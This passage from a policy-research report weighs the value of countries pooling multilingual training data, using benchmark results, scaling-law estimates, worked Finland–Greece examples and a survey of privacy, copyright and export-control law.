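The questions test more than local knowledge. The researchers drew on Chinese licensing exams, American exam materials and university courses to produce 405 scenarios, which a language model helped draft. They replaced Chinese institutions with American counterparts, such as the Chinese sequence of building permits with the American one, but kept general theories of how cities grow. Some questions therefore test planning knowledge that is the same everywhere. The Chinese and American sets are also in different languages, so a model might do worse on the Chinese set because it is weaker in Chinese rather than because it knows less about China.

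A language model scored the simpler answers, and five experts assessed the harder ones. The best of nine versions of the scoring instructions gave a rank correlation of 0.67 between automatic and expert scores on a sample of 60 scenarios. That is high enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but a difference of two or three points means little.

The study also cannot single out training data as the cause. Deng and colleagues did not examine or vary any training data, and models from different countries also differ in size, tokeniser and fine-tuning. Two of the models started from Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, so they share the same pretraining text and any difference between them arose later. The version fine-tuned by an American institute scored 24.1 points higher on the American questions. The version fine-tuned by DeepSeek, which the study counts as Chinese, scored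 3.4 points lower on them.

More Chinese text in training probably helps with questions about China, but this study does not show how much. To find out, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on different amounts of Chinese planning text and test them in the same language.

A model's country of origin also seems to affect its recommendations. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemini and GPT favoured American brands and destinations, while DeepSeek's choices were more balanced. These results concern preferences rather than knowledge, and comparing finished models again doesn't show what caused the difference.

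### Exams from 86 countries

Exams written for local candidates give a broader measure of regional knowledge. For *INCLUDE*, Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) collected 197,243 questions in 44 languages from 52 countries, covering school subjects, professional licences and driving tests. GPT-4o answered about 77% of a sample correctly. But the team labelled whole exams as regional or general, so a general question in a law exam counted as regional.

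*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026), the successor to *INCLUDE*, has more than 220,000 questions covering 91 languages and 86 countries, each with an English translation. It labels every question with country and language separately, because the same question can have different answers within one language. For example, Greek speakers should drive on the right in Greece and on the left in Cyprus.

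The table gives accuracy by type of question, where guessing would score about 25%.

| Model and language of the question | Same answer everywhere | Answer varies by country | Regional, widely documented | Regional, mainly in local sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, original | 81.1% | 77.7% | 86.4% | 75.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, English | 75.5% | 69.7% | 81.7% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.5, original | 78.7% | 76.2% | 86.1% | 72.5% |
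| GPT-5.5, English | 76.0% | 71.6% | 82.5% | 63.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, original | 77.0% | 75.9% | 83.3% | 67.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, English | 76.0% | 67.7% | 82.2% | 60.8% |
| Qwen 3-32B, original | 64.3% | 54.6% | 62.7% | 43.1% |
| Qwen 3-32B, English | 71.6% | 58.2% | 72.6% | 45.1% |

All the models do worse on facts found mainly in local sources, such as folk practices and local historical figures, than on widely documented facts about the same places. The four commercial models tested score an average of 14.5 points lower on the local facts.

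The four commercial models are less accurate on the English versions of the questions, by about 2 points when the answer is the same everywhere and by 8.5 points when it depends on local sources. Some of the difference may come from translation, because a local dish or instrument can be hard to recognise under an English name. The larger drop on local questions still fits the ECLeKTic results, in which recall was best in the language of the original text.

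Qwen 3-32B and most of the other open-weight models do better in English on every type of question. Their weaker command of the original languages seems to outweigh any advantage those languages give in recall.

The boundaries between the types are not exact. GPT-5.5 assigned the labels, and people who independently labelled a sample agreed with it 76% of the time.

### What a partner's local text is worth

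Greek text helps a model answer questions about Finland even less than its effect on loss suggests. It contains little about Finnish law or customs, and the model may fail to recall what it does contain when the question is in Finnish. To get this knowledge into a model, Finland has to use its own Finnish and Swedish archives.

The same weakness makes Greek text more valuable to anyone who needs to know about Greece. A Finnish bank that lends to Greek companies can't replace Greek court rulings with any number of English web pages. A native-token equivalent is the wrong measure for the bank because it counts how much Finnish text the Greek text replaces and leaves out the information about Greece.

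Retrieving such text when it is needed may work better than training on it. In Bajpai and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.0 Flash did far better when given the relevant article than any model did without it. A search system that finds the right Greek ruling and passes it to a model could therefore serve the bank better than a model trained on the whole archive. But the system would need continued access to the archive, and it would have to find the right document.

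In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well models use foreign-language documents. They gave eight models a question and two Wikipedia articles on the same subject, one in English and one in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali. Only the non-English article contained the answer, and they kept only questions that a model got wrong without the articles. GPT-5.5 and the other closed models answered almost equally well whether the question was in English or the other article's language. Three open-weight models with 8 billion parameters scored 12 to 18 points lower when the question was in English.

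When Ki and colleagues altered the English article to contradict the other one, the models instead tended to follow the article in the language of the question. If Finnish and Greek records disagree about a shipping accident, a model given both could answer the same question differently in Finnish and in Greek.

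## Laws on moving training data across borders, and what already moves

A Finnish bank can search Greek court rulings only if someone sends them to Finland or gives the bank's system access to them in Greece. Whether the law allows this depends on what the texts contain and which border they cross, not on their language.

Training data can move between Finland and Greece with few legal restrictions because both countries belong to the European Union. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets personal data move freely between member states. Since 2019, EU law has also barred member states from requiring other data to stay on their territory, except for reasons of public security. Anyone pooling Finnish and Greek texts would still need the right to use each text for training, but would rarely need permission to move it. A partner in India, China or the United States would face more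 rules, which depend on the kind of data.

| Kind of data | Examples | Main limits on sharing it | Does it cross borders now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web text | Blogs, news sites, forums | Copyright opt-outs, and privacy law for personal details | Yes, through web crawls |
| Licensed works | E-books, newspaper archives | Copyright and the terms of the licence | Yes, where the rightholder agrees |
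| Personal and platform data | Patient records, private messages | Privacy law, national-security rules, company terms | Some, under conditions |
| Government records | Court rulings, parliamentary debates | Secrecy and privacy | Published records do |
| Task data from specialist firms | Expert-written answers, simulated workplaces | Mostly contracts | Yes, for a fee |

### Public web text is already pooled

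Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation in California, has collected web pages since 2008 and gives copies to anyone for free. XLM-R's training text came from Common Crawl, as did the text in FineWeb-2, which includes 54 billion tokens of Finnish. A developer in Greece can already download those tokens without asking anyone in Finland, so an agreement between the two countries to exchange public web text would mostly give each country text it could already get.

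A partner could still add pages missing from Common Crawl, which visits only part of the web, takes only some of the pages on large sites and leaves out whatever is behind a login. Many national libraries crawl their own country's websites more thoroughly, although the law often lets them show the results only on their own premises. A Greek partner would also know which Greek sites are worth keeping. Better filtering closed most of the gap between bilingual and single-language models in the English–French experiments, so this knowledge may help more than the additional pages.

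Legal limits apply to public text too. The GDPR covers personal details even on open web pages, so a developer needs a legal basis to train on them. Copyright also covers most web pages, whether or not the author claims it.

### Copyright and the right to mine text

Training involves copying, so a developer needs a licence or an exception in copyright law. A 2019 EU directive provides two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of text. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural institutions such as libraries mine works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them. Article 4 lets anyone with lawful access mine works for any purpose, unless the rightholder has opted out. For online works, the opt-out has to be machine-readable.

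Other jurisdictions have different rules. Japan's copyright act permits copying for data analysis if it does not unreasonably harm the rightholder, and it gives rightholders no general right to opt out. American courts decide case by case whether copying is fair use. In June 2025, for example, a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic could train on books it had bought, but that fair use did not cover its library of pirated copies.

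These exceptions cover copying for analysis, and the European ones give no general right to share the copies. The National Library of Greece may be allowed to mine a newspaper archive for research without being allowed to send it to a company in Finland. A treaty between the two governments would not solve this by itself, because authors and publishers hold the rights. The partners would need licences from them, or they could run the training where each archive is held.

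A developer that wants to sell in Europe can't avoid the opt-outs by training in Japan. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting opt-outs and to publish a summary of their training content. Its recitals say this should apply wherever the training took place.

### Personal data leaving the EU, China and the United States

The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data to countries outside the European Economic Area. Transfers are simplest when the European Commission has decided that the receiving country protects personal data adequately, as it has for Japan, South Korea and Switzerland. Otherwise, the sender normally needs safeguards, such as standard contract clauses that bind the recipient.

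The Future of Privacy Forum's *Geopolitical fragmentation, the AI race, and global data flows* describes weaknesses in this system. Adequacy requires protection "essentially equivalent" to that in the EU, which many countries find hard to achieve. Approvals are slow, and politics can undo them. The EU's top court has twice struck down arrangements for transfers to the United States. A data pool that had relied on such a decision for years could lose its legal basis partway through training.

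China's Personal Information Protection Law offers three main routes for sending personal data abroad: a government security assessment, a certificate or a standard contract. Rules from March 2024 exempt most companies from all three if they export non-sensitive data on fewer than 100,000 people in a year. Companies need the security assessment if they export data on more than a million people in a year, or sensitive data, such as health records, on more than 10,000. They also need it to export any "important data", a separate category that can include non-personal data if its misuse could harm national security or the economy.

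The United States long opposed controls on data transfers, but a Department of Justice rule, *Preventing Access to US Sensitive Personal Data and Government Related Data* (2025), took effect on 8 April 2025. It prohibits or restricts deals that would give six countries (China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela) access to bulk sensitive data on Americans. Bulk means, for example, health data on more than 10,000 people or precise locations for more than 1,000 devices, and the restrictions apply even if the data is anonymised. The rule was still in force in July 2026, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

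Finland is not on the list, but the rule could affect a pool with an American partner. An American company that sells such data to a Finnish buyer must make the buyer agree not to resell it to the six listed countries. A pool that included both American health data and a Chinese partner would be almost impossible.

European law is stricter than American law for ordinary text, because the American rule exempts data that is lawfully available in widely distributed media and the GDPR does not. Even the name of the actor who dubs Brad Pitt in German is personal data under the GDPR. A developer who removed every such name before a transfer would also remove many of the facts that make a partner's text useful.

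Moving a trained model instead of its training data does not necessarily avoid these rules. European data-protection authorities said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, South Korea's regulator ordered the Chinese payments company Alipay to destroy AI models containing personal data that had reached China in breach of Korean law.

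Another problem is that platform companies hold most private messages and much of what people post behind a login, so a government can't contribute this text to a pool unless the companies cooperate or a law compels them to.

### Government records, where states have most to offer

An agreement between governments could make more data available here than anywhere else, because governments hold the records. Copyright is also less of an obstacle, because neither Finnish nor Greek law protects official texts such as statutes and court decisions. The bank's Greek rulings could therefore move to Finland once the courts had removed or lawfully cleared the personal details.

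Existing open-data programmes are of limited help with language. The EU requires members to open "high-value datasets". The German Marshall Fund's *Where Transatlantic AI Cooperation Can Still Work* lists their six themes as geospatial data, the environment, weather, statistics, companies and mobility. Most of this is numbers and maps. Unpublished rulings, permit decisions and official correspondence would teach a model far more about how a country works, but they are also the hardest to share because of secrecy and privacy.

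Finland and Greece already share one large collection of text: EU laws, which the EU publishes in all 24 official languages, including Finnish and Greek, and lets anyone reuse. The versions are translations of the same texts, the kind of data that helped models connect languages in Yang and colleagues' maths experiments. But they cover little of Finnish or Greek national law.

### What export controls cover

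Export controls are licensing rules for goods, software and technical information that could have military uses. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes three main ways they apply to training data.

Under export controls, a dataset can count as "software" if it is specially designed or modified for the development, production or use of an item on a control list, such as a weapon component. It can count as "technology" if it is information required for such an item to reach its controlled performance. A catch-all control also covers unlisted items when the exporter sends them for use in nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for military use in a country under a UN arms embargo.

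Export controls generally exempt information in the public domain and basic scientific research. Finnish novels and Greek forum posts would therefore normally be exempt, while labelled sensor recordings made to guide a missile might need a licence.

SIPRI suggests looking for signs of a dataset's intended use in how it was prepared. Selecting, labelling and structuring data for a purpose shows what the finished model is for. Arms producers often commission their own datasets, which makes those easier to classify. The test works badly for pretraining text, which is unlabelled and serves thousands of purposes. A general dataset could end up in a military system without containing any sign of that use, and controlling all such data would seriously disrupt ordinary trade and research.

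States also interpret "specially designed" and "required" differently, so a pool shared by five countries might need a licence in only one of them. Enforcement is hard because officials can't inspect a file transfer at a border as they would a crate. Some researchers may not realise that they count as exporters.

### China's draft controls on models trained on its data

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) proposed a more direct link between data and export controls in a draft revision of its catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The draft adds 23 AI technologies and was open for comment until 15 November. Exporters had to start registering transfers of the listed technologies immediately, without waiting for the final version.

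According to the Chinese news site ifeng's *What Is the "Chinese AI Ban" About?* (2026), the draft would ban exports of models trained on China's "core data" and restrict exports of those trained on "important data", whatever their size. Core data, the most sensitive category in Chinese law, covers matters such as national security and the foundations of the economy. Under the draft, a partner that lawfully contributed important data to a model trained in China could still have to wait for a licence before receiving the model.

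The controls would still allow much of today's trade. Xie and Huang (2026), of the state news agency Xinhua, report that installing a restricted model abroad would count as exporting it, but providing access through a website, an app or a programming interface would not. Technology already public would be exempt, and releasing a model openly would qualify for an almost automatic licence. DeepSeek and MiniMax, two Chinese developers, had already registered and gone ahead with open releases and foreign licences, according to ifeng.

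The United States also applied export controls to finished models in 2026. In July, the Commerce Department cleared Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Kelley and DiMolfetta, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, 2026). Partners who pool training data therefore need to settle where the finished model will be kept and which government could block its export, even if all the training text was free to move.

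### Task data for sale

Specialist firms now write much of the task data that the leading developers use. Dagher, a law and philosophy student at Yale, describes the business in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026), published in Lawfare, a legal website. One firm, Mercor, assembled 256 professionals with an average of almost 13 years' experience to build simulated companies, with internal files and working software, where AI agents could practise and take tests. A realistic copy of a workplace chat program costs about $300,000, and buyers pay four or five times the ordinary price for exclusive use of such an environment.

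Almost no laws restrict these sales. The American rule on bulk data does not cover data that does not relate to an individual, such as an invented company's accounts. By one count that Dagher cites, four American firms have more than 75% of the market.

Dagher wants the president to extend the rule to task data. Vendors could not sell to listed Chinese developers, and would have to find out who owned any other customer and what the data would be used to train. Public datasets would remain unrestricted, partly because American law protects the export of informational materials. Dagher argues that the controls would be enforceable because the vendors have only a few large customers, and that they would raise China's costs even if some data leaked.

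The size of the trade gives some support to this argument. According to Dagher, China's six largest AI developers spend over $500 million a year with American data firms. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* traces the estimate to Forbes, which said "about" $500 million, and notes that the figure covers a broader category of services than training environments.

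The data's effect on Chinese models is less clear. Dagher quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis, which believes access to such environments "played a huge part" in improving two of them. That is an informed opinion, but no published experiment compares the same model with and without the American data. Chinese developers could also build their own environments, which would take labour and computing power, or learn from the outputs of American models.

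Chinese state media have attacked the idea of cutting these ties. People's Daily Online's *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety in AI* (2026) notes that one American supplier earned only about 2% of its quarterly revenue in China, and treats political pressure over so small a share as a sign of anxiety. But a supplier that earns so little there could probably afford to lose the business.

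Such a rule would also affect other countries. A Finnish–Greek project could still buy American task data, but the vendor would ask who owned the project and who would receive the data, and might be unable to sell if the project had a Chinese partner. Since English reasoning tasks translate well, access to the American market may matter more to Finland than a regional pool of task data.

### Apertus, a Swiss model built from public text

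Developers can train a model on public text in many languages without any agreement between governments. The two Swiss federal institutes of technology and the national supercomputing centre did this with Apertus, which they released in September 2025. According to *Apertus*, an announcement from EPFL, one of the two institutes, they trained it on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, and 40% of the data is not English. That is about 6 trillion tokens, including text in Swiss German and Romansh, the smallest of Switzerland's four national languages.

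Hugging Face's model card, *Apertus 70B 2509*, gives a total of 1,811 languages. Divided evenly, 6 trillion tokens would come to more than 3 billion per language, but web text is very unevenly distributed. The 54 billion tokens of Finnish in FineWeb-2 would make up about 0.4% of the training data if the developers used all of them once, and most of the languages have far less.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues (2025) say in *Apertus* that they used only openly available data and retroactively respected website owners' robots.txt files, which tell crawlers which pages to leave alone. According to The Decoder's *Swiss AI Initiative introduces Apertus as a fully open language model*, the developers applied the opt-outs of January 2025 to all earlier crawls. If a newspaper allowed crawlers in 2019 but blocked them by January 2025, the developers also removed its 2019 pages.

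The Decoder adds that the developers filtered out copyrighted material, but it is more accurate to say that they left out text whose owners had objected or whose licence did not permit the use. Nearly everything recent on the web is under copyright, so the claim can't be literally true of a corpus drawn from it. An opt-out in robots.txt is also imprecise, because the website's owner sets it and the text's author may want something else.

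To stop the model from reciting its training text, the developers used the "Goldfish objective" (unrelated to Chang and colleagues' Goldfish models). It leaves some tokens out of the loss during training:

loss = −(1/m) · Σ G_i · ln P(token i | all tokens before it)

G_i is 0 for the omitted tokens and 1 for the others, and m is the number of remaining tokens. The preceding words determine which tokens to omit, so the same ones are omitted each time a passage recurs. The model is never trained to predict them, and it tends to make mistakes at those points when reciting the passage.

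In November 2025, a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they could reproduce. The ruling could matter for any pool that moves models across borders instead of text. A model that can't reproduce its training text is easier to defend against such a claim and less likely to reveal personal details.

Apertus is strong evidence that pooling text across languages is feasible, but weak evidence that it improves a model. A country of nine million people assembled text in more than 1,000 languages with no treaty and no exchange of archives. But a good score in German or Romansh would not show that the other languages helped unless it beat the score of a baseline trained on the same German or Romansh text alone. Even that comparison would prove little for Romansh, because there is so little Romansh text that a model with 70 billion parameters could learn hardly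 anything from it alone.

Because the data and the training recipe are public, other researchers could run that comparison on a smaller scale. They could train one model on the Swiss national languages and English and another on the full mixture, then compare their performance in Romansh. Few commercial models allow this, because outsiders don't know what text the models were trained on.

### The case for keeping data together

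There is also a strategic argument for sharing data, which does not depend on pooling lowering a model's loss. *Internationally Fragmented Data Could Lead to Geopolitically Antagonistic AI* (Tran, 2026), a brief for the Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, warns that if countries stop sharing data, their models might give conflicting accounts of the world. The EU restricts data to protect privacy and China does so to control information, so the text available for training in each jurisdiction could diverge. Tran argues that mistrust between countries would grow as people and governments came to rely on these models, and that military use could lead to unintended escalation.

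The first step of this argument is doubtful. Transfer rules do little to divide public web text between countries, because developers everywhere can download it. Privacy law mainly removes details about individuals and leaves in place what people in one country write about its neighbours. Chinese censorship does change what people write and read, but an agreement to share data would not undo it.

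American and Chinese models recommend different brands and destinations, which is some evidence for the next step, but no one has shown that training data is the reason. Pooling might not remove such differences. Tran concedes that a global dataset would contain many contradictions, and Ki and colleagues' results suggest that a single model trained on Finnish and Greek archives could still give Finns and Greeks different accounts.

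The German Marshall Fund makes a narrower proposal. It wants the United States and the EU to pool public datasets for purposes such as cancer diagnosis and weather forecasting, building on an agreement they signed in 2023. For health records and other sensitive data, it recommends federated learning, in which the data stays where it is. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own patients' records and sends only the updated parameters to a central server. The server combines the updates into one model and sends it back, and the cycle repeats.

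Finland and Greece could in principle train a language model this way on archives that are not allowed to leave the building, but it would take considerable resources. Each archive would need enough computing power to train on site, and for a model with 3 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, every full exchange would transfer about 6 gigabytes in each direction. The method also does not guarantee privacy. The German Marshall Fund acknowledges that people can sometimes be re-identified and that jurisdictions disagree about what counts as anonymous.

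Pooling language data is already official policy in Europe. In 2024, a group of EU states set up the Alliance for Language Technologies, a consortium meant to gather text and speech in European languages and support shared models. The members are all under the GDPR and the same copyright directive, so they avoid most of the legal problems of pooling data with China or the United States.

### The case for local control

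Others want the people who produce language data to decide who uses it. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy, which the Future of Privacy Forum quotes, refers to enabling African countries "to self-manage their data and AI". It also mentions regulated data flows within the region, so local control does not have to rule out pooling.

Language communities, as well as states, sometimes ask for control over data. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, built speech recognition for the Māori language from recordings its community contributed. It has refused to give the recordings to large technology companies because it believes Māori should benefit first from tools built on their language. A data agreement signed by the New Zealand government would not settle who should control the recordings.

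The experiments on transfer strengthen the bargaining position of such communities. If a developer needs hundreds of English tokens to replace one token in a language with little text, the holders of that text have something the developer can't easily make up for by buying more English. But refusing to share also disadvantages speakers, who may have to use commercial models that handle their language badly.

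Control over a text is most useful before it is published. Once the text is on the open web, crawlers may copy it, and a later opt-out works only with developers who choose to respect it, as those of Apertus did. A community or country can still set conditions on the use of recordings and archives that are offline, such as a minimum share of the training for its language or the right to a copy of the finished model.

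## What pooling is worth to two jurisdictions, worked through

Conditions like these are worth negotiating only if the pool itself is worth having. The case for pooling rests on five premises:

1. Training is short of text.
2. The partner holds text that the country can't already get.
3. Training on that text improves the model in the country's own language.
4. The model has room for a second language.
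5. Nothing cheaper would do the same job.

If any of these is false, an agreement to share data brings little.

### How short is the supply?

The best-known forecast comes from Epoch AI, a research institute. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the size of Google's index from the number of results Google reports for 100 words whose frequency in web text they knew. Their median estimate was 250 billion pages. The average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about four bytes. Allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, they estimated that the indexed web contains 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 to 2,100 trillion.

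Much of that text is of poor quality. Villalobos and colleagues assume that developers can use 10% to 40% of it after removing duplicates, and that training on the same text several times is equivalent to having three to five times as much text. This gives an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens. The largest known training sets had 10 to 15 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. If that trend continued, training sets would reach the size of this stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median estimate of 2028.

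The forecast counts tokens in every language equally. English makes up about 45% of the pages in Common Crawl, and other estimates of its share of the web run from 20% to 59%. Villalobos and colleagues use these figures only to check the total. Adding all languages together makes sense only if a page in Finnish helps a model about as much as a page in English, which is a very strong assumption about transfer. But even if the other 55% of the text were worthless, training sets growing 2.4-fold a year would use up the English text only about eleven months sooner than forecast.

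Such dates have slipped before. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier estimate by Villalobos and others that high-quality English text would run out by 2024. The AI Index Report 2026 repeats the newer range, according to Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter*. That range has now begun, but several leading developers don't publish the size of their training sets, so outsiders can't tell how close those developers are to the limit.

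Finnish text is already scarce, so Finland doesn't need a forecast of scarcity. A common rule from the Chinchilla work is to train on 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, one pass through the 54 billion tokens of Finnish in FineWeb-2 is enough for a model with 2.7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Most languages have far less text. Muennighoff and colleagues note that one filtered web collection has on the order of 100 million tokens each for Basque, Punjabi and Slovenian.

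### Text that only the partner has

A country that is short of text doesn't necessarily need a partner. Common Crawl holds about 130 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the estimate for the indexed web. If it covers the same share of Finnish pages, Finland could add about three times as much Finnish text as Common Crawl already holds, before filtering, by crawling its own web more thoroughly.

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion tokens that search engines can't reach. Using all of them would postpone the shortage of training data by only about a year and a half, and would seriously violate users' privacy.

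How much a partner's collection adds depends on how far it overlaps with what a country already has. Verma, Calo and colleagues (2019), in *Federated Learning for Coalition Operations*, studied allied armed forces that share training data, with funding from the US Army Research Laboratory and the British Ministry of Defence. By their test, a partner gains if

Q_new · (1 − ν_new) > Q_old · (1 − ν_old)

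where Q is the size of a collection without duplicates and ν is the share of it that is noise.

Suppose Mexico and Spain each hold 100 billion tokens of Spanish, and 80 billion tokens in each collection come from the same web pages. Their pool has 120 billion distinct tokens, so each country's collection grows by 20% instead of doubling. If a tenth of Mexico's text is noise and everything Spain adds is noise too, Mexico has 90 billion clean tokens both before and after pooling, so it gains nothing.

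The formula comes from a simple model of learning, not from experiments with language models, and it doesn't cover text in another language. But Verma and colleagues also distinguish the quality of data, which depends only on the data, from its value, which depends on what the recipient already has and wants to do. A carefully edited Greek encyclopaedia may be high quality but have little value for a Finnish model already trained on the English Wikipedia.

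### Training on the same text again

Before adding Greek, Finland could train on its Finnish text several times. Muennighoff and colleagues tested the effect of repeating data by training more than 400 models, mostly on English. One model with 8.7 billion parameters trained four times on 44 billion tokens, slightly less text than FineWeb-2 has in Finnish. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of a model trained once on 178 billion tokens.

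Their formula for effective data has the same form as the function S in ATLAS, with λ set to 1/15. Four passes count as 3.7 and sixteen as 10.5, and no number of passes counts as more than 16.

The formula gives the point at which adding foreign text becomes a better use of a jurisdiction's computing power than repeating its own. Finland should train on its own text about 17 times before adding Greek if a Greek token is worth a third of a Finnish one, and about 36 times if it is worth a tenth.

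More recent work suggests that the switch comes earlier. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared repeated training with measured results for fresh text instead of relying on a fitted formula. They found that a token in the second pass is worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. The average repeated token falls to half the value of a fresh one after

critical number of passes ≈ 2.7 · (training tokens per parameter)^0.24

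which is about 5.5 at 20 tokens per parameter and 10.6 at 300. The last pass is then worth less than the average, so Greek text worth a third of Finnish would already be competitive after about five passes.

Chai and Xiong also found that repetition can make a model worse. In about a quarter of the repeated runs they could check, the model ended with a higher loss than one trained on the same text once. The formula from Muennighoff and colleagues can't represent that increase. The risk grows with model size when the amount of text is fixed. With a billion unique tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. A country that wants a large model can therefore usefully repeat its text fewer times.

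Mixing in other text helps with this. Sedova and colleagues found that a model can go through a scarce collection 15 to 20 times if it trains on plentiful fresh text at the same time. They saw the same pattern when they mixed scarce maths pages into ordinary English web text, so the added text doesn't have to be in another language or specially related to the scarce text. Free English text can therefore play this role for Finnish, and Greek text has no obvious advantage over it.

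Finland has two more options that need no partner. It can filter its data less strictly. When Sedova and colleagues ranked English web pages by quality, a model trained repeatedly on only the top 1% reached a loss of 2.80, while one trained on roughly the top 10% reached 2.33. Finland can also add computer code to the training data. Muennighoff and colleagues report that mixing in Python can help as much as doubling the text, even when the tests contain no code.

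### Two languages of equal size

The premises about transfer and model capacity are easiest to test together in a numerical example. Suppose Finland and Greece each have 60 billion tokens in their own language and plan to train a 3-billion-parameter model. These amounts are invented, but the exchange rates come from ATLAS.

For twice as many languages at the same loss, those rates are 1.18 times the parameters and 1.66 times the total text.

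| | Two separate models | One joint model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 3 billion each | 3.55 billion |
| Finnish text | 60 billion tokens | 49.7 billion tokens |
| Greek text | 60 billion tokens | 49.7 billion tokens |
| Training compute, where one separate model is 1 | 2 | 1.96 |

As with four languages, pooling saves much more text (17% per language) than compute (2%), and the larger model takes more compute to run.

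If Finland and Greece each already hold 60 billion tokens in their own language, they would want to use them all. A joint model trained on both collections does as well in Finnish as a Finnish-only model trained on 72 billion tokens. The Greek text therefore helps Finland as much as about 12 billion more Finnish tokens would, or one Finnish token for every five Greek ones.

A second pass through the Finnish text would be worth 52 to 61 billion tokens by Chai and Xiong's estimate, four or five times as much as the Greek text. But it also takes more compute. Training a separate model for two passes doubles the compute needed for one, whereas each country's half of the compute for the joint model is 1.18 times the one-pass amount. The two options are about equally good per additional unit of compute, and Finland could combine them, but it can make the second pass without anyone else's agreement.

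The gain from the joint model depends on ψ, the small transfer exponent in ATLAS. If ψ were zero instead of −0.04, the joint model would save no text and would need 2.37 times the compute of one separate model, compared with 2 times for two separate models. The estimate of ψ is also an average over many language mixtures, and the value for Finnish and Greek is probably worse because they share neither family nor script.

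The result also depends on the partners paying for the larger model. With model size fixed, foreign text slightly hurt performance on average in ATLAS, and Foroutan and colleagues found neither harm nor a clear benefit from adding English. So when both languages have plenty of text, adding the second causes a modest loss in performance, and either country gains little that it couldn't get by reusing its own text.

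### A large language and a small one

Suppose a country with 500 billion tokens in its language considers pooling data with a country that has 5 billion. Ignoring repetition, the ATLAS formula counts a country's own text in full and multiplies its partner's text by a weight, τ. For the small language, let τ be 0.01, which lies between the rates at which English text replaced Arabic (about 1/300) and Finnish (about 1/80) in earlier experiments. For the large language, let τ be 1, which is far too generous because it treats the small language's text as native, but gives an upper limit on the large country's gain.

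| Situation (billions of effective tokens) | Small language, no agreement | Small language, pooled | Large language, no agreement | Large language, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the text is public | 5.0 | 10.0 | 500 | 505 |
| Nine-tenths of each collection is public | 9.5 | 10.0 | 504.5 | 505 |
| None is public, and τ for the small language is −0.005 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 500 | 505 |

In the first row, the small language doubles its effective text and the large one gains at most 1%. Their reductions in loss differ even more, because additional text helps less when there is already a lot. On the curve that Longpre and colleagues fitted to English, adding 5 billion tokens lowers the loss by 0.10 when starting from 5 billion, but by only about 0.0002 when starting from 500 billion.

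Public text removes most of the benefit of pooling. In the second row, the small country already has 450 billion tokens of the large language from the web, so the agreement raises its effective text by only 5%. A small language paired with English is in a similar position, because the large English collection is free to download.

In the third row, foreign text does harm. If the countries only exchange data, the small one can leave the large one's text out of its training and stay at 5 billion, but it can't do this if they have agreed to train a joint model. The formula also becomes unreliable here. With a weight of −0.1, within the range ATLAS measured for mixtures with equal shares, it would give the small language an impossible −45 billion effective tokens.

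Repetition also shrinks the gain in the first row. Four passes through the small collection count as 18.6 billion tokens by the formula from Muennighoff and colleagues. Adding the partner's text brings the total to 23.6 billion, a gain of 27% instead of 100%. But the partner's text may make further passes safe, a benefit this calculation doesn't include.

Loss also doesn't measure everything the small country gains. Jeha and colleagues' largest model reached a best accuracy of 33.6% on the translated science test when trained on Arabic alone and 41.4% with English added, compared with 25% for guessing, although the mixed model trained on half as many Arabic tokens. The mixed model also answered 57.7% of the English questions correctly, compared with 29.6% for the Arabic-only model, so a small country that adds a large language gets a model that works in both.

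The best real example of a small language gaining from pooling is Northern Sámi, spoken in Norway, Sweden and Finland. It was the smallest language in *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality*, where joint training helped it and English most consistently, while most other languages did better with a model of their own. English was by far the largest, so size alone doesn't decide which languages gain. The three countries could also pool their Northern Sámi text, which would add native tokens that count in full instead of relying on transfer from other languages.

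### When the partners share tasks instead of text

These calculations don't apply to task data, where a few thousand examples can matter more than billions of tokens. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, adding English examples of task types missing from the training data raised the model's Tamil accuracy in deciding when to call a tool from 70.7% to 91.3%, without any Tamil examples of that task. Adding 2,000 Tamil examples of other tasks raised Tamil scores by 7.9 points on the tasks the training data already covered, but did not improve scores on the missing ones.

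The language of the examples and the kind of task therefore seem to contribute separately. A small country can write a few thousand examples in its own language and take the kinds of task it lacks from English examples. It is also as likely as a large country to have a kind of task that nobody else has collected, so the gains from pooling examples could be much more equal than those from pooling text.

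The result comes from one lightweight fine-tuning method tested on three base models, and some transfer was harmful. For example, English retrieval examples made retrieval in Tamil much worse. Partners would need to test each kind of task in every language before adding it to the pool.

### Translation and synthetic text

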